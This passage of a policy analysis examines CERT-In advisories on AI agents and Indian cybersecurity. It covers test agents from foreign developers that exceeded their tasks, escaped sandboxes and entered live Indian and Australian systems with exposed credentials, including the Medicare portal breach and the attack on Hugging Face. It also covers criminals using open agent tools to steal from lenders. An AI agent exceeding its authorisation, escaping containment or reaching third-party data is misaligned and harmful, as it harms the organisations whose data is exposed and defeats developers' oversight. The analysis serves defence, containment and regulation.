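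India still has reason to fund models. The Mission's models also have uses outside cybersecurity, so it would be unfair to judge the whole budget by how many flaws they find. Bal sees an opening for smaller models that do specific tasks and run inside a financial institution's own data centre. For example, Indian developers might do well at building models that spot fraudulent messages in Indian languages, since Param 2 already supports all 22 scheduled languages. Such models are a more realistic goal for the next few years than matching Mythos.

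The government could tie part of the developers' funding for vulnerability work to the number of flaws that engineers confirm and repair with a model's help. Sarvam and BharatGen would then have a reason to reduce false alarms and work with the teams that install the patches. Some of the money should go directly to those teams, since they will have more to repair whichever model finds the flaws.

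## AI agents under test that entered Indian and Australian systems

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In disclosed intrusions by AI agents that foreign developers were testing. The developers told CERT-In that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, reached live systems belonging to Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. The agents used working passwords and keys, so faster patching would not have prevented the intrusions. The disclosure was India's first official account of such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). CERT-In published it in advisory CIAD-2026-0049, which also covers criminals who use free AI tools.

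### What the developers reported

CERT-In did not name the developers, models or affected organisations, or disclose how many organisations and records were involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites an unnamed senior official as saying that the agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and had mostly entered the systems of IT services and financial companies. Neither developer answered the newspaper's request for comment.

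The official described two cases. In one, agents working on research data from an American company ended up inside the systems of an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did backend work for that company. In the other, agents found an Indian enterprise's passwords stored in plain text, without encryption.

In a preliminary assessment, the official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers had alerted the government in time. CERT-In has not published when the agents entered the systems or when the developers reported it, so outsiders can't tell how long the developers took to raise the alert.

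None of the affected organisations had noticed anything, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Business Standard's "most" is too weak for these cases. These are only the cases that developers found, so they can't show how often Indian organisations catch an agent. A company that noticed such an intruder would probably have reported an ordinary attack by an unknown person, and CERT-In would have had no reason to connect it with a developer's test. The cases also leave out any developer that did not search its records, or that searched them and did not disclose what it found.

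### Why the agents got in

Programs use credentials such as passwords, access tokens and API keys to gain access to other programs. (An API is an interface through which programs exchange data.) Engineers sometimes write these credentials directly into their code or configuration files for convenience, then upload the files to a public repository. Anyone who reads them there can log in. Deleting a credential from the current version doesn't help much, because the repository keeps earlier versions.

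Excessive permissions make a leaked key more harmful. A billing program may need to read only one table of invoices, but if its cloud account has permission to read the whole database, anyone who finds the key can read the whole database too.

An agent doesn't need advanced hacking skills to exploit either mistake. If a server refuses its request for data, it may look for another way to finish its task, and a key in public code is an easy one. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that CERT-In observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations. Stopping one agent therefore doesn't protect the victim, because another can find the same key until the owner replaces it.

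Nobody noticed because a login with a valid key looks like normal activity. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, which sells security products, told Business Standard that such access sets off no alarms. Software that looks for malware or repeated failed logins has nothing to detect. The volume of activity may still reveal the intruder, so CERT-In recommends alerts for bulk reads and bursts of requests, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026).

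CERT-In also tells organisations to search their code and its history for credentials, replace any they find and check from outside that the old ones no longer work. If someone has used a credential, the organisation should treat the whole environment as compromised until forensic specialists have cleared it. A small firm could do the search in a few days with free tools, but it may struggle to pay for the forensic work.

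### The Hugging Face attack

Developers began disclosing more cases after an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a restricted environment. The models got out through an unknown flaw in the software the environment used to fetch program packages, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. They then entered Hugging Face through exposed access and exploited software flaws to run code on its servers, as iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* describes.

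Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, later told Australia's parliament that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of them, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise. Meta reported that a similar error at an outside testing firm had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service.

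CERT-In has not explained what prompted the Indian disclosures, but they too came from internal reviews. The timing makes Hugging Face the likely cause.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

The Australian case has a much fuller public record because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events.

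OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server, without a password, by sending them through the public reporting page. The agent read internal program files, retrieved non-public statistics and created a small test file on the server.

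| Period | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 15 September | Services Australia read the email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Nine days later OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

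The agency then rated the impact as "low", and the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September. The rating was reasonable for the data, which included no patient records as far as OpenAI could tell. But ministers would care that an agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and the rating didn't account for that. CERT-In could avoid a similar delay by sending any report that involves an AI agent to a senior official the same day, whatever data is involved.

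OpenAI apologised on 29 September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026) and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend, and Pearlman (2026) suggests in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that his absence spared the company some attention. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, which he admitted was not enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. It will also notify victims before it fully understands an incident.

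The Indian cases were worse in one respect, as iAfrica points out, because agents there read personal data. Yet the Indian public knows far less about them. Some secrecy is justified while the owners replace their keys, and Australian officials also wanted it. The Services Australia security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. But by the end of November, Australians could read the company's notice and much of their government's reaction to it. CERT-In could publish the dates and the number of organisations involved without helping an attacker.

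#### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The published wording of Recommendation 3 is weaker, telling the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no reporting duty or start date yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

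Officials will also study a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. If a similar offence covered AI agents, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the developer intended the intrusion, and the case would depend on how well the developer had contained its tests.

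OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a formal report doesn't establish that.

### What CERT-In asks of developers

CERT-In wants developers to keep test environments separate from real systems. The network should block every connection by default and permit only the destinations that a task requires. Instructing the agent is not enough, since the agents in India had already exceeded their authorisation. Tests should use imitation systems, fake credentials and disposable servers.

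These measures suit hacking tests, which rarely need the real internet. If Anthropic's tests had been properly isolated, its models could have attacked the same kind of target without reaching a real company. The measures suit research tasks less well. An agent that studies medical spending needs government statistics, so a list of permitted destinations might well include the Medicare portal. A filter that checks only the destination would then have let the attack through, because the agent used one of the portal's public pages.

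For such tasks, CERT-In's other advice matters more. It says a developer should define which systems and actions are in scope, and the agent should stop automatically if it enters a third party's system or finds credentials from outside the test. An independent operator should also be able to stop it. CERT-In asks for real-time monitoring and warns against relying on transcripts read after the test. The Medicare dates support that advice. Even if OpenAI had told Australia as soon as it recorded the breach, the portal would still have been open for 54 days, whereas an alarm on 19 June might have ended the intrusion that morning.

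When an agent accesses a real system, the developer should promptly notify CERT-In and the affected organisation, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The notice should at least include the times of access, the addresses the agent used and the credential it found. The organisation can then replace that credential immediately and search its logs for the agent's other activity.

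Old logs may be the only way to check a developer's account of a breach. OpenAI's notice reached Australia 83 days after the breach. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days would have had one week left to save those from the day of the breach. CERT-In recommends keeping logs for 180 days, which its 2022 Directions already require.

All of this is advice. To hold foreign developers to it, India would need a law with consequences.

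### Does the Information Technology Act cover an agent?

Under section 43 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000, a person who accesses a computer or copies its data without permission from the owner, or from whoever is in charge of it, must compensate the victim. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime, with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹500,000 or both, but only if the person acted "dishonestly" or "fraudulently".

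An agent is not a legal person, so a victim would have to show that the developer accessed the computer by means of the agent. That seems a fair description, because the developer started the program and ran it on machines it controlled. Someone who runs a web crawler is similarly responsible for the pages it fetches. Even if the developer had told the agent to stay within the task, that should not be a complete defence, because section 43 does not require intention or knowledge. In the Noida case, permission from the American client would not be enough either, because the client was not in charge of the Indian firm's computers.

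No Indian court appears to have decided the point. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the Data Security Council of India released a discussion paper in October on who bears the consequences when agents act independently, so the industry also considers the matter unsettled.

Compensation may be small. The official who decides a claim has to consider the victim's loss, any unfair gain and whether the conduct was repeated. If only the agent saw a company's records, the company may have lost little beyond the cost of the forensic work, which it could sensibly claim. Reuse of the same credential in separate operations would count against a developer, especially one that already knew of the first intrusion.

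The crime in section 66 fits much less well, because it requires a person to act dishonestly or fraudulently. Acting dishonestly means intending to cause someone a wrongful gain or a wrongful loss, and acting fraudulently means intending to defraud. An engineer who starts a test and goes home doesn't intend any of these. Prosecutors would have a better case if the engineer knew the agent was inside a company's systems and let it continue to collect the data.

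Section 70 sets a stricter rule for computers that the government has declared "protected systems", which include Aadhaar's central database. It punishes unauthorised access, or an attempt at it, with up to ten years in prison. The section does not mention dishonesty, so a prosecutor could argue that no bad intention is necessary. That argument might fail, because Indian courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless the statute clearly excludes it. Even so, an agent that strayed into Aadhaar's database would put its developer at much greater legal risk than one that entered the Noida firm's systems.

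Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has the same gap in mind. HeadTopics reports that he said nobody should be able to argue they did not know "the computer was loaded".

#### Acts committed abroad

Section 75 extends the Act to offences and contraventions that a person of any nationality commits outside India, if the conduct involves a computer, system or network located in India. The Act therefore covers a test conducted in San Francisco that reads records on a server in Mumbai.

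The test depends on where the computer is, regardless of its owner's nationality. If an Indian company keeps its customer records in a cloud data centre in Singapore, an agent could read them there without touching a machine in India. The company could argue that the agent also went through its network in India, but in some cases that won't be true. Permissive cloud accounts were one of the weaknesses CERT-In found, so this gap may matter in practice.

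Having jurisdiction also does not guarantee that India can enforce its law against the company. India's extradition treaty with the United States generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the main American computer crime law covers intentional access. An engineer whose agent entered an Indian system by accident would therefore be very unlikely to be extradited. A compensation order is easier to use because OpenAI and Anthropic have business in India. However, their local subsidiaries are separate companies that probably did not run the tests, so the victim might have to ask an American court to recognise the order.

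### Who must report within six hours?

The six-hour rule comes from the Directions that CERT-In issued on 28 April 2022. They apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies. The six hours also start when someone else tells them about a listed incident, such as unauthorised access or a data breach. A company that disobeys can be prosecuted, with up to a year in prison for those responsible, a fine or both.

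The Indian victim clearly has a duty to report, and its six hours start, at the latest, when the developer contacts it. If they start when an email arrives, a company that checks its security mailbox once a day can miss the deadline before anyone reads the message. On that basis, Services Australia would have missed a six-hour deadline by about 30 hours.

It is much less certain that the foreign developer has to report, though there is a respectable case that it does. The Directions do not limit "body corporate" to Indian companies, and CERT-In's FAQs extend them to foreign firms that serve users in India, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. The FAQs also place the duty on whichever entity notices the incident, which here was the developer.

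However, the tests had nothing to do with those sales. A failure to report takes place in America, and a developer could dispute that staying silent "involves" an Indian computer under section 75. NDTV describes the six-hour rule as applying to Indian entities. The strongest evidence that the developers had no legal duty to report is that CERT-In called the disclosures "voluntary". If it believed they were legally bound, it would have had no reason to use that word, and it would have had to ask whether they had met the deadline.

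The rule also assumes that an incident is a distinct event that somebody notices. CyberPeace's *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk*, a commentary on CERT-In's April advisory, makes a similar point about the Act and continuous AI attacks. A developer that scans a billion runs may get thousands of automatic flags, most of them harmless. It could say it noticed an intrusion only when an engineer confirmed it weeks later. A rule for developers should start the reporting period at the first credible sign that an agent entered a real system, and let the developer correct its report afterwards.

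The 2022 Directions also required VPN providers to keep records of their customers, and several large providers responded by removing their servers from India and serving Indians from abroad. A request for a brief notice is far less intrusive, so a developer probably wouldn't withdraw over it, but it might withdraw over large fines or criminal charges against staff.

### What data protection law adds

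The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 puts more pressure on the Indian victim than on the developer. The Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government set in November 2025. Organisations that decide how to use personal data will then have to protect it with reasonable safeguards and report any breach to a new Data Protection Board and each person affected. Penalties go up to ₹250 crore for poor safeguards and ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach.

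An agent that reads customer records without authority causes a breach under the Act, even if the access is not malicious and the developer deletes the data. A company that had left its database password in a public repository would struggle to defend its safeguards. Until the new duties start, section 43A of the Information Technology Act requires companies to compensate people for losses caused by negligent handling of sensitive personal data.

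An outsourcing firm like the one in Noida may not have to report the breach to the Board. That duty does not apply if the firm handles only the data of people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, though the firm must still keep the data secure. Its client would still expect to hear about the breach, and foreign law may require this.

The Act applies to processing outside India only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, which a developer's test usually isn't. The Board could argue that the processing took place in India because the agent retrieved the records on an Indian server, but this argument is also untested.

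A developer's logs may contain copies of the records its agent read. The victim needs these copies to work out whose data was exposed, but after that nobody has a good reason to keep them. CERT-In could ask the developer to lock the copies, give the victim a list of what they contain, then delete them and confirm that it has done so. These steps don't require a ruling on who broke the law.

### Would penalties stop companies from coming forward?

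In every known Indian case, the developer chose to report the incident. A company that expects a fine for each report will be tempted not to report the next incident.

A company's temptation to hide an intrusion depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent, which may be too high if no victim has noticed anything. If the fine for a reported intrusion is ₹1 crore, the expected fine for hiding it is lower unless the penalty for concealment exceeds ₹20 crore. At a 25 per cent chance, the penalty need only exceed ₹4 crore. If a prompt report carries no fine, any penalty for concealment favours reporting. Concern for reputation and the risk of employee leaks change these amounts, but a higher chance of discovery or a lower fine for reporting still makes hiding less attractive.

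Relying on goodwill would still be a mistake. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia, and in that time its chief executive met the deputy prime minister. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that notifying was at their discretion. They have an interest in a rule that also binds their competitors, and supporting a duty to notify commits them to less than supporting fines for the intrusion itself. Their support at least makes it hard for them to object when India asks for the same duty.

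The penalties should therefore fall mainly on late reporting and concealment. Australia seems to be moving this way, since HeadTopics reports that companies can expect some protection if they report on time. That protection shouldn't cover a developer that keeps making the same mistake after a warning, and it shouldn't remove the victim's claim for compensation under section 43. A developer that can predict the cost of a forensic check is unlikely to hide an intrusion to avoid paying for one.

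A duty to report applies only to intrusions that a developer knows about, so it can discourage developers from looking for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and under a harsh rule it would have been safer not to search. India could also require developers that serve Indian customers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, which would make failing to look a separate offence. That would need new legislation, such as the AI law the IT ministry is preparing, and it would be easier to enforce if other countries required the same, as the EU already does in part.

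CERT-In could act sooner by using its existing powers to issue a new direction. The direction could explicitly name foreign developers, give them 48 hours from the first credible sign of an intrusion to report it, and set out what the notice must contain. Courts can hear a case about a breach of CERT-In's directions only if CERT-In files the complaint, so CERT-In could also announce that it won't file one against a developer that reports on time. It can't promise that the police won't open their own case under section 66, but that section requires dishonesty, and a company that promptly reports its own accident is hard to portray as dishonest. The direction should also give developers a contact address that CERT-In staff monitor day and night.

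## Attacks on Indian lenders with freely available AI tools

In CIAD-2026-0049, the advisory on the test intrusions, CERT-In also warned of criminals who use AI agents to steal money from Indian companies. Their attack tools are free to download, so there may be no developer to monitor the attack or warn the victim. CERT-In found this campaign through its own forensic work and threat hunting, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*.

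The tools were made for security testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by attacking their systems. Several agents can work in parallel for hours or days with little human help. CERT-In said the tools had cut the time from break-in to final damage "from days to a few hours". Attackers returned within days, and on a larger scale, to victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses, according to PTI's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026).

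### Four warnings in six weeks

Most of the known victims are non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which make loans but have no banking licence. When an NBFC approves a loan, its software sends a bank an instruction to pay the borrower, using an API and a secret key that shows the instruction comes from the lender. On 9 October, CERT-In warned in advisory CIAD-2026-0046 that intruders were stealing these keys and sending their own payment instructions. The money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and withdraw it quickly. The lender's checks on borrowers never ran, and the bank had no obvious reason to refuse the payments because the instructions came from an approved server with a valid key.

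On 4 November, CERT-In gave the name Crafty Falcon to a group that had broken into NBFCs, fintech firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. Vengattil and Manikandan report in *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* that CERT-In listed four of the group's tools: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. CERT-In did not say who was behind the attacks or where the group operates. Investigators can give such a name to a set of similar attacks without having identified the attackers.

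Infosecurity Magazine's *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* sets out the measures CERT-In recommends against the group. The main ones are:

| What CERT-In observed | What it advises |
|---|---|
| Entry through test systems left on the internet | Separate test systems from live ones, with no shared passwords, keys or databases |
| Attacks at weekends and on holidays | Monitor around the clock, with more staff and lower alert thresholds at those times |
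| Transfers of ₹1 before large ones | Hold or review a large payment to a new payee that follows a tiny one |
| Altered copies of the company's own apps | Trust no app, and check every transaction on the company's server |
| Use of newly published flaws | Patch internet-facing applications quickly and filter their traffic until then |

CERT-In also tells companies to watch for servers that contact AI services without a good reason, because an attacker may be running an agent from inside the network.

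The dates of some thefts support the advice on weekends. One Delhi lender lost ₹2.75 crore between Friday 18 and Monday 21 September. But two Mumbai lenders lost about $2 million from accounts at ICICI Bank on a Thursday and Friday in October, so extra weekend staff would not have helped them.

A small lender can separate its test systems without spending much. Monitoring costs more, because keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees.

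CERT-In's warning of 20 November, CIAD-2026-0062, covered unauthorised payments at lenders, companies that provide services to banks, and technology suppliers that support government-linked payments, according to Khaleej Times' *India cyber agency warns of unauthorised payment transactions* (2026). Attackers altered business records or approval settings, then let the normal payment process run. This is harder to catch than a stolen key because, if someone changes a supplier's account number in the records, the company's own software sends the money to the wrong account with the right key and all the usual approvals.

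### Where the ₹300 crore figure comes from

CERT-In's November advisories did not give loss figures. The widely reported figure of ₹300 crore (₹3 billion) comes from investigators. Live Hindustan's *AI साइबर अटैक* relays what appears to be the earliest account, an Economic Times report that put the thefts at about ₹300 crore over roughly two months, with around 150 complaints across India. The Indian Express' *12 NBFCs lose over Rs 65 crore in three months* attributes nearly the same numbers to a senior Delhi Police officer, but over three months. Financial Express' *NBFCs lose over Rs 300 cr in cyberattacks* draws on that article, so these reports may all rest on a single police tally. The ₹300 crore is more than a third of the ₹782 crore that India's 2025–26 budget allocated to cybersecurity, according to the government's press bureau, PIB.

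The figure for Delhi and its suburbs is easier to check. The Indian Express lists twelve cases with losses that add up to ₹65.4 crore, the same total police gave. Police seized ₹18 crore before it left the mule accounts, so the lasting loss is about ₹47 crore. It is unclear whether the national figure subtracts such recoveries.

Even the Delhi list may be incomplete. The Economic Times counted more than 25 complaints in the city. It also described a lender there that lost ₹7.5 crore and then another ₹7.25 crore a few days later, and neither amount is on the list.

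Six of the twelve lenders on the list had already lost ₹33.8 crore by 5 October, four days before CERT-In issued its first warning. Five more reported losses worth ₹21.1 crore after the warning, although some of these thefts may have happened earlier. CERT-In restricted the distribution of its early October advisory, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that only some of the later victims had received it. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what defenders know, but it does not help a small lender that does not receive the advisory. CERT-In could have sent every NBFC a short version with only the defensive steps.

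### How much of the damage comes from AI

CERT-In traced every recent agent attack it examined to conventional security lapses. These included exposed keys, old APIs that companies had forgotten to switch off, and internet-facing control panels without multi-factor authentication. In its 9 October advisory, CERT-In referred only to "the possible use of AI-assisted offensive tooling". Gaurav Tyagi, who heads Delhi Police's cyber fraud unit, said his officers had found traces of AI, but he attributed the thefts largely to weak public-facing systems.

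Police have publicly tied one ₹3 crore theft to an AI tool, CyberStrikeAI, which is about 1 per cent of the reported national loss of ₹300 crore. The true share is probably higher, because the attackers deleted logs and investigators are still examining the link between the tools and the other cases. But the evidence doesn't support headlines that attribute the whole loss to AI.

Criminals were already using this method in August 2025, when they stole about ₹49 crore from the Bengaluru lender Whizdm Finance in two hours. They sent 1,782 transfers to 656 accounts through the company's payment API, according to Hindustan Times' *VPNs, mule accounts and Telegram*. The New Indian Express' *Plumbers and hackers gang steal Rs 47 crore from Bengaluru NBFC* (2025) puts the loss at ₹47 crore and the time at two and a half hours. Police said the organisers had hired hackers in Hong Kong. Neither report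 mentions AI. The theft was nearly four times as large as the largest on the Delhi list.

AI may instead have made it worthwhile to rob smaller lenders. The reported national loss is about ₹2 crore per complaint. A team of hired specialists might ignore a lender with so little to steal, but an agent can search many lenders for the same old mistake at little extra cost. Other gangs copying the Whizdm theft could also explain the larger number of victims, and the two effects are hard to separate without a comparable count for 2025.

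The evidence on speed is also mixed. CERT-In's "few hours" describes one campaign. Delhi Police said the malware typically stayed in a lender's system for seven or eight days while the intruders learned how the lender paid out loans, and officials cited by The Economic Times put this period of study at 10 to 12 days. A lender that checked its systems every day could have noticed such an intruder before any money moved.

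In The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, said the lesson was about "our organisations failing to do their job". He is right about what to fix, since removing an exposed key stops both human thieves and AI agents. But AI makes the repair more urgent, because an agent may now find a forgotten test server within days, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

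### What the Chinese link shows

The security company CrowdStrike is the main source for the Chinese link. It said ARTEX was made in China and that attackers had used it against South Korean banks since late September. It also said a China-linked group had used the tool to spy on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Delhi Police say CyberStrikeAI is also Chinese. CERT-In did not say that a state had sponsored the attacks on Indian lenders.

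The link is based on who made the tools and who used them before, which is weak evidence about who robbed the lenders. ARTEX was freely available until October, when its developer made it private after reports of the South Korean attacks. Hackers' location may also reveal little about who planned a theft. In the Whizdm case, the hackers were in Hong Kong, but police said the organisers were two Indians in Dubai. India would need much more evidence to hold Beijing responsible.

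### The tool, the model and the host

"Chinese AI tool" can refer to the attack tool, the model or the host, and India would have to approach different people about each. The attack tool is a program that gives a model a goal, runs the commands the model generates and returns the results. The model uses those results to generate the next command, and many tools let the user switch models. The host is whoever runs the model, which may be its developer, a cloud company or the attacker.

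| Part | Who can intervene | How | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tool | Its developer or the website that distributes it | Remove the code | Existing copies keep working |
| Closed model | The model's developer | Train it to refuse, block requests and close accounts | The attacker can switch to another model |
| Open-weight model | The model's developer, before release | Train it to refuse | Users can remove the refusals with further training |
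| Host | The company that runs the model | Suspend the account and give police its records | The attacker can use another host or their own machines |

Removing a tool is probably the least effective response. CERT-In found many copies on servers in several countries, and some of the copies had been renamed. ARTEX builds on PentAGI, another of the four tools, so someone could make a new version from the same base.

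Investigators have not publicly confirmed which models the thieves used. Experts cited by Live Hindustan suspect open-weight ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Even if they are right, a company hosting the model may be able to stop the attack. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so many criminals would find it easier to rent access from such a company. Its account, payment and usage records could also help police find them.

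CERT-In can order an Indian company that hosts an AI model to provide information, but it would need a foreign host's voluntary cooperation or another government's help. Criminals who run a smaller model on their own computers have no outside host. Victims should therefore save any records of connections to AI services, because these may show whether there is a company to contact.

### How much time restricted release buys

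Keeping a model like Mythos from the public delays attackers until an open-weight model can do the same work. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. With the same lag, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November, so the head start could have been almost over when news of CERT-In's access came in November. The lag for Mythos may well be longer, since the estimate compares models on test tasks and Mythos may have been an unusually large advance.

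If a bank takes three months to apply a patch, a four-month head start leaves only one month to find the flaw and write the patch. Restricted release therefore most helps organisations that get access at the start and have staff ready to make repairs. Developers can give defenders another head start by restricting each new model, but defenders have to be ready to use it each time.

The delay did little to protect the lenders that were robbed, because the attackers already had a model that was weaker than Mythos but good enough to find a key in public code.

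### Small lenders and their suppliers

India had 8,502 registered NBFCs on 15 October. Investigators told The Economic Times that the thieves mainly chose those with around ₹1,000 crore of business or less, which tend to have weaker security. But the Delhi list also includes Hero FinCorp, a much larger lender, which lost ₹12 crore in August.

Many smaller lenders check only once a week or once a fortnight whether the money they paid out matches the loans they approved. They may learn of a theft when a customer asks why a loan never arrived, and by then the thieves have emptied the mule accounts. Checking daily would give police a better chance of freezing the money.

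Small lenders also depend on other companies to host their websites and connect them to banks. One supplier's security can protect or expose hundreds of clients at once. When ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies in 2024, India's payments operator disconnected the company to stop the attack from spreading. Customers of nearly 300 small banks that relied on C-Edge then lost access to payments, according to Business Today's *Ransomware attack cripples payment systems at nearly 300 small Indian banks*. An official said the outage affected only about 0.5 per cent of national payment volume, but some of those customers may have had no other account.

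CIAD-2026-0062 is more worrying than its lack of loss figures suggests, because an attacker inside a supplier's system could alter payments for many of its clients, even if each client had secured its own network. Before choosing a supplier, a lender should find out who can change payment records there and how quickly it would learn of any change.

### What the financial regulators require

The Reserve Bank of India supervises both the NBFCs and the banks that make their payments. It can issue binding rules and fine those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises brokers, funds and stock exchanges, so its rules do not normally apply to a company that only makes loans.

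| Date | Regulator | What it required or advised | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SEBI | A cybersecurity framework for securities firms | Binding |
| By June 2026 | Reserve Bank | Stronger defences against AI-assisted attacks and controls on firms' own use of AI | Advisory |
| July 2026 | Reserve Bank | New cybersecurity directions | Binding |
| Late October 2026 | Reserve Bank | Proof of compliance with existing rules and details of readiness for AI risks | Demand from the supervisor |

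The Reserve Bank had issued its advisories by 5 June, when Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said the bank was fully prepared for AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The advisories told firms to find weaknesses in their payment systems, APIs and cloud services before attackers did, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). The first large theft on the Delhi list came ten weeks later. The advice was sound, but many lenders evidently had not followed it.

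The Reserve Bank's rules have also been lightest for the companies the thieves prefer. Its main directions on technology governance, from 2023, left out the lowest tier of NBFCs, those with assets below ₹1,000 crore. Some difference is reasonable, because a small lender can't afford every control that a large bank has. But a thief who steals a ten-person lender's key can send crores to strangers in an hour. The Reserve Bank could base its rules for payment APIs on how much money a company can move rather than on its size.

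Under SEBI's 2024 framework, the main stock exchanges set up shared security centres for smaller firms. The Reserve Bank could arrange something similar to spread the cost of monitoring across small NBFCs. If 50 of them shared a centre with 20 staff, each would pay for less than half an employee. The centre would need strong protection, because an intruder there might reach all 50 lenders.

CERT-In's recommendations on payments are not yet binding. CERT-In could turn some of them into binding directions, like those it issued in 2022. But the Reserve Bank is better placed to set binding rules for lenders, because it already inspects them and can require their banks to apply the same check.

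### An independent check on each payment

Lenders could have stopped most of these thefts by comparing each payment with a record the attacker can't change. Suppose a customer, Meera, borrows ₹200,000 and asks for the money to be paid into her account ending in 4417. When the lender approves the loan, it sends the details to a separate checking system with its own passwords. The payment software can read these details but can't alter them.

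An attacker then breaks into the loan system and replaces Meera's account number with that of a mule account ending in 9082. The lender's software prepares the payment as usual, but before the money leaves, the checking system compares the instruction with its own record.

| Detail | Record at approval | Payment instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan number | 2041 | 2041 | Match |
| Amount | ₹200,000 | ₹200,000 | Match |
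| Payee's account | Ends in 4417 | Ends in 9082 | No match |

The system holds the payment, and an employee phones Meera on the number in her original application. The check also works if the thief has stolen the lender's API key and invented a payment, because the invented loan number has no matching approval. The system marks each loan as paid out, so a thief can't send the same payment twice.

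The checking system needs the separate record because, if it looked up the account number in the loan system at the time of payment, it would find 9082 in both places and allow the transfer. An attacker who changed the number before approval would still get past the system. To catch that, the lender can ask the receiving bank whether the account is in Meera's name.

The check has to happen before the payment. At the speed of the Whizdm theft, a lender that compared its records every 15 minutes could still have lost about ₹5 crore before it noticed. The lender's bank is the best place for the check, because an intruder in the lender's network can't switch it off there. The lender would need to send the bank a list of approved loans, using a different route and a different key from the ones it uses for payment instructions.

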